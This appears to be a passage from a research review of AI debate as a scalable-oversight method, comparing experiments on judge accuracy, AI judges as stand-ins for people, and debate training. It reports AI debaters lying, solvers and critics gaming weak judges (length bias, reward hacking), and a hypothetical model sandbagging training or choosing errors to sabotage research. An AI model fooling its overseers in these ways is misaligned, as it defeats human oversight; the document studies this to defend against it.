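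Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether a model's beliefs affect how persuasive it is. They used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it 300 questions five times each and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models debated one another in three turns of about 200 words each, and a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged.

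All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. The researchers see this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

However, some positions are easier to defend whatever the debater believes. One question is whether a judge should take a bribe to let off a clearly guilty defendant, and the debater who has to argue for taking it starts at a disadvantage. The AI judge also seemed to favor particular answers. When it judged the same question 24 times in simultaneous debates, with different debaters on each side, it picked the same answer 84.5% of the time on average. If it favored the answers the debaters believed, they would have won more often when defending those answers, even if they argued no better.

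Ratings of individual arguments gave the opposite result. The researchers showed GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the side the model believed and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

The researchers draw their explanation from studies of people, for whom lying takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. They say it is unclear how far this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5-chat saw each argument on its own and rated how well it was made, not which side was right. A debater with the harder case may need more examples to make it, and may still lose because the case is weak.

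Whatever the explanation, these results caution against using human tells to judge AI. People who tell the truth tend to give more details, but these models offered more evidence when arguing against their beliefs. A judge who took more evidence as a sign of sincerity would tend to favour the insincere side. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study could not measure how this affects judge accuracy.

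The same study found a large advantage in speaking second. In sequential debates, the second debater could answer the first within each round and had the last word. Each pair of models met in 290 such debates, including repeats with the speaking order reversed. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than the roughly 145 debates expected if order did not matter. If the honest debater always spoke second, this advantage would look like a benefit of honesty. Randomizing the order prevents that, but the judge will still make some errors because of who spoke second.

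### A judge who was right without seeing the source

In the experiment with three fictional worlds, the stronger AI judge was right in a suspiciously high share of the 318 debates, about 98%, even though it had no access to the worlds or the fact-checker.

Part of the explanation may be that the dishonest debater did not contest damaging facts, as in the debate about the blockade. But the wording in that debate may also have given the dishonest side away. The correct answer that the honest debater had to defend is 48 words long and includes a date and a percentage, while the wrong answer is 29 words long and has no figures. In the one round quoted in full, the honest debater repeats both figures and never uses "likely" or "unlikely", while the dishonest debater gives no figures and uses those two words four times in total. This is a single example, but if most of the 106 questions follow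 the same pattern, a judge could score well just by choosing the more specific side.

One way to distinguish leakage from legitimate inference is to ask whether the dishonest debater could remove the clue without weakening its case. It could easily stop hedging, so hedging is leakage. But answering an objection may require another false claim, which the honest debater can then attack. A judge who counts an unanswered objection against the dishonest debater is therefore using debate as its inventors intended.

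Whether exact figures help identify the honest side depends on the debate's rules. In a debate with verified quotes, a liar can't make up a passage, so it is informative if only one side can produce one. In the fictional-world debates, the liar could have invented a percentage or denied the honest debater's, and a judge with no access to the source could not have told who was right. The judge's inference from undisputed facts was reasonable, but it worked only because the liar tried neither tactic.

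The weaker judge was right in 81% of the same debates. This doesn't settle the question either, because a stronger model is probably better both at following arguments and at noticing patterns in style. The stronger judge was also a copy of the model that wrote the speeches, which may have made it more sensitive to differences between them.

### How to test for tells

The easiest check is to have judges answer without a debate, as Khan and colleagues did. In their study, judges could tell little from the answers alone about which side was dishonest. The fictional-world experiment did not include this check.

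Fictional worlds would also allow a stricter control. The experimenters could write two versions of each world, one in which the blockade strengthened the economy and one in which the blockade weakened it, and use the same two answers for both. A judge who always preferred the more detailed answer would be right in only one of the two versions, or 50% of the time. Any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the debates, though it could still come from their style rather than their arguments.

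Researchers could measure the effect of style by training a program to predict the honest side from features such as sentence length, hedging and mentions of the opponent, with all names and facts removed. They would need to test it on questions it had not been trained on. With 318 independent debates, random guessing would usually be right between 44% and 56% of the time.

A higher score would show that tells exist but not that the judge uses them. Suppose the program is right in 70% of debates, and the judge is right in 95% of those but only 50% of the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is 81.5%, but it is no better than chance in the debates where style misleads the program. That would be a strong reason to suspect that the judge relies on style, although the same pattern could appear if honest debaters write more confidently when they have better arguments.

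Paraphrasing tests more directly whether judges rely on tells. A model that has not seen the source rewrites both sides in the same plain style, and new judges read the result. Lower accuracy could mean that the original judges relied on tells or that the rewriting damaged the arguments. As a control for such damage, the same model could rewrite the speeches while keeping each side's original style. Verified quotes would have to stay unchanged, so any tells in the choice of quotes would remain.

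Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues appear to have paraphrased the speeches or tried to predict the honest side from style. Khan and colleagues did count words and quotations, but they used the counts to compare strong debaters with weak ones.

Experimenters have paid more attention to length. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters who revised their arguments after criticism won more often but also wrote much more, so the researchers could not tell whether the revisions or the extra length had persuaded the AI judge. Their limits of 70 to 150 words per argument still let one side write twice as much as the other, so a stricter test would pair arguments of nearly equal length.

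Matching the amount of detail is harder, because details are often part of the argument. An honest debater who has to leave out figures loses real evidence. The liar could instead be required to add figures, and would then have to invent some, which may give the honest debater more to attack.

The most demanding test uses debaters who lie well. Michael and colleagues came fairly close with human debaters, most of whom belonged to a university debate team and had practice defending assigned positions. With AI debaters, Khan and colleagues selected persuasive drafts, and Radhakrishnan at Anthropic rewarded a model for convincing the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues went further by training a model through debates against itself.

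Judges became more accurate with Khan and colleagues' selection of arguments and with self-play training. Kenton and colleagues also found marginally higher accuracy with stronger debaters. These results are some evidence that judges weren't right mainly because the lies were clumsy, since better debaters should then have made them less accurate. But all of these methods improved honest and dishonest arguments together, so tells could have become rarer and lies harder to spot, while better honest arguments more than compensated.

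Training only the dishonest debater at first would separate the two effects. Experimenters would train it to win with wrong answers and measure how far judges' accuracy fell. They could then train the honest debater against this opponent. If accuracy recovered, the honest debater had only lacked practice. If it stayed low, the earlier score had probably depended on the dishonest debater's lack of skill.

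## Can AI judges stand in for lay people?

Researchers often use AI judges because they can collect far more judgements from them than from people. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges, to cut costs and test new ideas faster, and their experiments took about five million calls to AI models. Training needs even more judgements. Elasky and colleagues point out that human ratings are expensive and usually arrive in batches, after the model being trained has already changed.

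An AI judge can stand in for lay people only if changes to the debate rules affect its accuracy as they would affect theirs. If an extra round or a ban on outside sources makes the AI judge more accurate, it must also make a layperson more accurate. An AI judge that will do the supervising itself, by contrast, only has to be accurate. Most experiments also assume that the gap between a weak model and a strong one resembles the gap between a person and a future AI system.

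### Nine sets of questions

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test, using nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters could quote a source text that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of those six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and the sixth combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

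Judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout. The comparison with judges who answered alone was less favourable.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, text hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden (text questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

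Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to benefit much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters that were copies of itself. The two judges between them in strength are therefore the fairest test, and they gained little or nothing from debate when no text was hidden from them. When the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, every judge did worse than when it was given the text itself instead of the debate.

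The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In half of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its side.

Asking AI judges to reason step by step before deciding made them less accurate or made no difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. If so, debate could help a judge with some training more than it helped these judges.

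### When a debater picks its side

Kenton and colleagues also compared consultancy and debate when the AI defends the answer it would have chosen. In this form of debate, its opponent has to defend the other answer. They selected these cases from debates they had already run, so no debater chose which answer to defend during the game.

In consultancy, judges mostly went along with the adviser, whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. The AI was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, so to match consultancy's overall accuracy on them, debate had to gain more than seven percentage points on wrong answers for each point it lost on right ones. It gained less than that, so judges were more accurate overall on these questions with consultancy.

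Debate may still be the better choice for training, because Kenton and colleagues consider catching the AI's mistakes the judge's most important task.

### A critic has to know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues dropped assigned sides. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

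The judges' score, macro-F1, is the average of one score for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with what share of the solutions that deserve it receive it. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
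|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the gain for code shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In those rows, judges improved mainly at rejecting wrong solutions.

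Pairs benefited when the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. In the last two rows, critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. The difference in their ability to solve the problems does not explain which pairs benefited.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a problem in which a program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A tree is a branching diagram, and a node's subtree consists of that node and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the nodes except the root hang directly from it. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic,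 the judge worked through a counterexample the critic gave, in which n and s are both 3 but the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program.

In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when n was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that listed the program as handling this input separately, but the program contained no such step. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of this judge's correct verdicts. The judge had done some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of the verdicts it reached without a critic, but in 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. With a critic, it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

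Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only that message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that one turn was as good as three.

Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. The critic had no advantage in the same two pairs where the judge failed to check, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The experiment also doesn't show what a layperson would do. Someone who can't read code might still follow a counterexample with three nodes, or might trust whichever side sounds more expert.

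### Letting the advisers agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which two different AI models start with different answers to a question. In each turn, they look for the point their disagreement rests on, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and answers the question.

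The researchers tested this on 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one adviser started with the right answer. The judges in the table were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from two advisers who never interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Choosing at random between the two advisers' answers would have scored 50%, so debate helped these judges only by narrowing the choice to those two answers. Disagreement resolution barely used the judge. When the advisers agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Copying the first answer of the better adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution did.

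With one pair of advisers, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge and ranked the three judges by how well they did alone. Compared with debate, disagreement resolution raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest and lowered it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the other two. A stronger judge can get more out of a debate, but its skill hardly matters if it accepts whatever the advisers agree on, which helps explain why disagreement resolution suits weak judges.

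Advisers can also agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. These researchers assume that advisers are generally honest and think that dishonest ones would defeat both methods. But debate is meant for advisers that may be dishonest. It at least gives one side a reason to expose the other, whereas if two dishonest advisers agreed on a lie, the judge would almost never object.

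### AI judges on questions that people also answered

Carro and colleagues allow a more direct comparison with people because they gave AI judges the same questions about unfamiliar technology as the human judges, with the same model as debater.

| Judge | Before the debate | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
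| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, which left few wrong answers for debate to correct. A judge who started at 85.3% accuracy, then abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates as the main human group, would finish at about 81.5%, not far from Claude Sonnet 4's result. At those rates, debate would lower the accuracy of any judge who started above 77%. Claude's decline is therefore weak evidence that it responds to debate differently from people. GPT-5.2 avoided a decline because it was harder to mislead, abandoning only 2 of its 168 right answers.

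Starting accuracy cannot explain Gemma's result, because Gemma would have finished at about 74% at the human rates but finished at 47.5%. Gemma had more knowledge of these subjects than the people did but was much worse at judging arguments about them. Lay people are closer to the opposite, since most adults can follow a plain-language argument about an aircraft they have never heard of. Using a smaller model therefore doesn't necessarily make the judge more like a layperson.

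AI judges have been better stand-ins when the answer depends on a story hidden from the judge. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate, consultancy and no help ranked in the same order by judge accuracy for people and for GPT-4-Turbo. Neither could have known the story in advance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when, as here, it supplies missing information and does not have to overturn an existing belief.

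### Can a model imitate a person's beliefs?

To make the starting points more alike, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false broad belief about each topic. The table shows how often judges with the false belief chose the right specific claim.

| Judge with a false broad belief | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 20.0% | 44.4% |
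| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate when it judged as itself and less accurate when it played someone with a false belief. Carro and colleagues told judges to answer authentically from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that models may have found these instructions contradictory. A model that keeps giving the wrong answer may be playing its part well, so its score is weak evidence of whether the debate would persuade a person who really held the belief.

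Rahman and colleagues got a very different result with the COVID-19 claims. They gave GPT-4o judges personas based on their human participants' age, education, politics and views on the virus. When the debaters knew these details, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. When the debaters did not know them, the AI judges were right 77.3% of the time. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

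The personas' beliefs may have done less damage here because, unlike the false beliefs about technology, they had little to do with many of the claims.

Rahman and colleagues see the higher score as a sign that such judges could be useful supervisors. But it is evidence against using them as stand-ins for people, because a faithful imitation of judges who score 70.1% would also score about 70.1%. GPT-4o without a persona matched that figure almost exactly, but it gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of debates. Two judges who were each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree in about 58%. GPT-4o therefore made some of the same errors as people, but also many different ones. Adding personas raised agreement after consultancies from 52.2% to 64.7%, but did not improve it after debates, where it was 66.1%.

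Confidence was also a poorer guide to accuracy for some AI judges than for people. Gemma's average confidence stayed above 93 out of 100 in every condition, even when most of its answers were wrong. The confidence of Claude judges with assigned beliefs depended more on whether an answer fitted the belief than on whether it was correct.

### Biases that people may not share

Some of the apparent effect of debate on small models comes from the order in which they read the arguments. Carro and colleagues showed the models each debate in both orders. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. If the correct side had always come first, debate would have seemed to raise Llama's accuracy by 9 points instead of lowering it by 12. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%, both below its accuracy before the debate, so order caused only part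 of its decline.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for either answer position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight AI judges and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places. Even strong judges sometimes changed their verdicts, so experimenters who choose a better model still need to vary the order. Kenton and colleagues found that bias toward one position was often larger in debates than when the same models answered questions directly, so an experimenter who measures it only on direct questions may underestimate it.

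Other preferences can affect which debater wins. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge preferred longer arguments, and Kenton and colleagues asked debaters to stay within 150 words per turn for this reason. They also noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, and speculated that models prefer writing from their own family. A debater could exploit that preference with an AI judge but not with a person.

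Before relying on an AI judge to compare two debate rules, researchers could have people and the model judge the same few hundred debates under both rules. The model would be a suitable stand-in only if changing the rule shifted its accuracy and people's accuracy in the same direction by a similar amount, including on questions where the judges started with the wrong answer. Similar overall accuracy would not be enough, as GPT-4o's verdicts on the COVID-19 claims show.

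## Does a judge's accuracy show that debate would train AI systems to be honest?

A judge's accuracy, whether the judge is a person or an AI, is measured against one set of debaters. Training changes the debaters by rewarding whatever wins. Whether training makes them honest therefore depends on whether honesty is the winning strategy with that judge, even against lies that nobody in the experiment tried.

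A less accurate judge can be better for training honest debaters, depending on the kind of errors the judge makes. Suppose a judge is right in 95% of debates, and in the other 5% the liar happened to use a kind of argument that this judge always believes. Training would reward that argument every time it appeared, and the debater might end up using it in every debate. Now suppose another judge is right only 60% of the time but errs at random, whatever the question or argument. Honest debaters would win 60% of their debates before this judge, so over thousands of debates training would still favour honesty.

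### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure of this incentive called the agent score difference. An AI argues for the true answer, and the judge states a probability p(true) that this answer is right. In a separate run, the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge states a probability p(false) that the false answer is right. The measure is

log p(true) − log p(false).

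If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false answer 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A positive difference means the AI does better by arguing for the truth. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs, and a gullible judge may give a high probability in both.

When the researchers let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The table applies a figure of exactly 90% to two imaginary judges.

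| Judge | p(true) | p(false) | Average probability given to the correct answer | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0 |
| Sceptical | 0.8 | 0.3 | 79% | 0.98 |

The judge who believes everything is more accurate, but the AI would get just as much reward by lying, so training with this judge would not keep it honest.

When two copies of a model debate and speak simultaneously, one transcript serves for both runs. The judge's two probabilities then add up to 1, so the measure depends only on the probability the judge gives the true answer. Judge accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to the incentive to be honest in this format, though only for the debaters in the experiment.

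Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as debaters and advisers. On a version of the score with a maximum of 2, debate scored about 1.4. Rewarding the AI for agreeing with what the judge already thought scored 1.24, and letting it make a single argument that the judge could not question scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, scored 0.28 to 0.37.

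The researchers conclude that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The researchers' instructions may also have contributed, because they told consultants, but not debaters, that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Debate's lead over the judge's own opinion was small compared with its lead over consultancy. The scores are averages, and the researchers suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a single successful deception by a very capable system could be disastrous.

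### Does training debaters to win help the judge?

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but they increased persuasiveness by selecting among drafts instead of training the models. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using the QuALITY questions and hiding the story from the judge.

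Their debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each. Training pushed the model towards the speech that made the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. They did not use the correct answers to calculate the debaters' rewards.

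The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers trained a consultant in a similar way, it convinced the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

They also tested what the judge gained from each part of a debate. The table gives averages over different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
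|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven points of the nine-point gap in judge accuracy between one consultant and a debate, even though the two consultants never saw each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates. Refutation, which is central to the theory of debate, therefore seems to have contributed little here.

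Training against an opponent still seems to have changed what the models learned. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training, while the trained consultant appeared to quote less and mostly repeated itself. Debaters that did better with the training judge also tended to do better with GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

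However, the researchers assigned the debater its answers, half of which were wrong, and trained it to argue well for either side. The experiment therefore shows that its debates became more useful to a judge, but not that a model trained this way would choose true answers for itself.

### An opponent can stop a model from fooling the judge

In 2026, researchers rebuilt the pixel game from 2018 to measure the AI's own answers. The judge, a small neural network, sees only 4 of the 36 squares in an image. A lone adviser names what the image shows and chooses all four squares. In a debate, an opponent chooses two of the four. The researchers varied how thoroughly both sides searched for squares that would sway the judge, from random choice to the best possible play.

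There are 58,905 ways to choose 4 squares out of 36, and a thorough search may find a set that makes a 3 look like an 8. As the lone adviser searched harder, it named the right class less often on all six versions of the image collections, with drops of about 3 to 23 percentage points. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly flat, and at full search strength it was between 4 points below and 2 points above its level when the squares were chosen at random.

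The experiment gives less support to the idea that debate uncovers the truth. Debate never did more than about 3 points better than averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of squares, which needs no debaters. Debate's advantage over a lone adviser disappeared when the researchers trained the judges on the evidence each method produced. On handwritten digits, for example, both methods then reached about 94% accuracy. The opponent mainly protected judges that did not know how the other side chose its evidence. This could still help human judges, who can't practise on thousands of debates whenever the debaters find a new trick.

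### Training a model on its own answers

A team at Google DeepMind tested debate more directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The solver could give any answer. A critic then argued that the answer was wrong, and a judge decided whether it was correct. The same model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 66% of the problems alone and did not change during training.

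The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run, where they rewarded correct answers directly.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned tactics that swayed the judge without improving the mathematics. Less than a third of the way through training, one such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak.

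| What the solver's reward depended on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Using the correct answers instead of the judge alone raised the peak by 4.67 points, from 72.63 to 77.30. Adding a critic raised it by 2.11 points, to 74.74, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That percentage is uncertain because the figure for correct answers comes from a single run. Debate would have closed 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower.

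The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed high than that its peak was slightly higher. Debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers, so a developer could not see accuracy start to fall and would not know when to stop training.

This is the best evidence so far that debate can improve a model's answers when the judge is weaker than the model. The critic did not become honest, though. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Some of its objections pointed out real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

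The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but the training rewards taught it to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as it had without the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test because a prompt is easier to overcome than a learned tendency to be dishonest. They leave the broader effect of debate training on deception to future work.

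### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early trials without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer text. This is judge hacking, which the DeepMind researchers think is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward if it wrote more. The solver's accuracy was similar under all three limits, and it remained stable at 150 words even though the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But some errors are too subtle to explain in 150 words, so a critic that finds one may be unable to show it to the judge.

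Convincing this judge of the truth was difficult anyway. In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to train only the critic. It learned to recognize wrong solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge they were wrong. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words. The critic began making confident false claims about the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply helped a lot, and training with the weak judge then produced a solver nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

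Another team's training runs, also from 2026, were less encouraging. The solver and critic were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the main judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The solver's accuracy rose, and it did better with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to condemn every solution forcefully, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones.

The solver kept improving while the judge got worse, which is possible if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. The judge is then right 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 95% = 42.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as an incorrect one, so the solver has good reason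 to be correct. It would lose that incentive if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, because the solver would then get no reward, whether or not its solution was correct.

The team blamed its rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection and had the last word. Both were also true in DeepMind's main experiment, so they can't fully explain why the results differed. The DeepMind researchers suggest that the other team's problems were too easy for its model. DeepMind's word limits may be just as important, given what happened without them. The other team also reported only one set of runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

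### Does the critic have to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took more than 52,000 calls and cost about $500. A weaker model acted as judge and scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then imitate a more skilful solver or critic by taking several attempts, such as ten, and picking the one that did best with the judge.

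The 28 test questions involved programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, picking the solutions that the judge liked best raised the solver's win rate but made its solutions less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this. Picking the critic's best attempts instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference. A reply from the solver raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where giving the solver more room to think helped more than debate did.

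These results suggest that an untrained critic may be enough. But in DeepMind's early trials, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than training without a critic. The two findings may both hold, because a solver in training can eventually find a trick that a fixed critic never learns to counter. Picking the best of ten attempts applies less optimization pressure than training, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method cannot reveal tricks that a model learns on one question and uses on all the others.

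Such tricks are a realistic concern. When DeepMind cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the solver's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest this happened because a judge may make the same mistakes on every problem, while each problem needs different mathematics.

### What a safety argument requires of human judges

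UK AISI has set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. Its outline imagines an AI system that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
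3. Continued training keeps the error rate from rising while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Judge accuracy bears mainly on the second claim. The first could be false even with a perfect judge if a model deliberately avoided certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. UK AISI does not yet know how to rule this out.

For the second claim, the outline requires a limit on human judges' systematic errors. It also assumes that an AI model will imitate those judges during training, so the model must not add too many systematic errors of its own. Random errors matter less. For example, two judges could both be 90% accurate. If one errs at random in 10% of debates, the honest side will win about nine of every ten debates on any question. If the other is always wrong about a particular tenth of the questions, the honest side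 will lose every debate on those questions, and the system will learn to lie about them.

Developers could look for systematic errors by running trial debates on questions with known answers, but judges who do well in mathematics may still do badly on questions that nobody can check. UK AISI also says it is hard to know what error rate would be low enough. That depends partly on how many mistakes it would take to cause harm. If a system takes 2,000 actions before its operators reset it, a 1% error rate allows 20 bad actions. The outline assumes that the system would choose its errors to do as much damage as possible, so 1% would be too high if ten well-chosen actions could sabotage the research.

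Debaters can also steer an argument towards whatever the judge gets wrong. For example, a judge might be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, while a liar can choose which of 100 smaller questions will decide the debate. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 100. In a separate post, UK AISI warns that trained debaters may present judges with very unusual questions, so a low error rate on normal questions offers little protection.

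The post proposes a rule to deal with this. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, but he has to commit in advance to which ones. Alice can then win only if her case would hold up even if the judge were wrong about all of them. Bob can defeat a case that rests on a single verdict by overruling that verdict, but if Alice has three independent lines of evidence, each sufficient on its own, he has to overrule all three.

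This makes it harder to win by exploiting a blind spot, but it may make it harder to win with the truth too. A reader of the post pointed out that the questions relevant to a narrow topic may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule every one that matters. The theory also assumes debaters with unlimited ability, and someone has to decide which questions to count in calculating Bob's share.

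### Would a jury be harder to exploit?

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris proposes another way to deal with blind spots, which is to have several people judge the same debate. A jury helps if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but it can make a shared bias worse.

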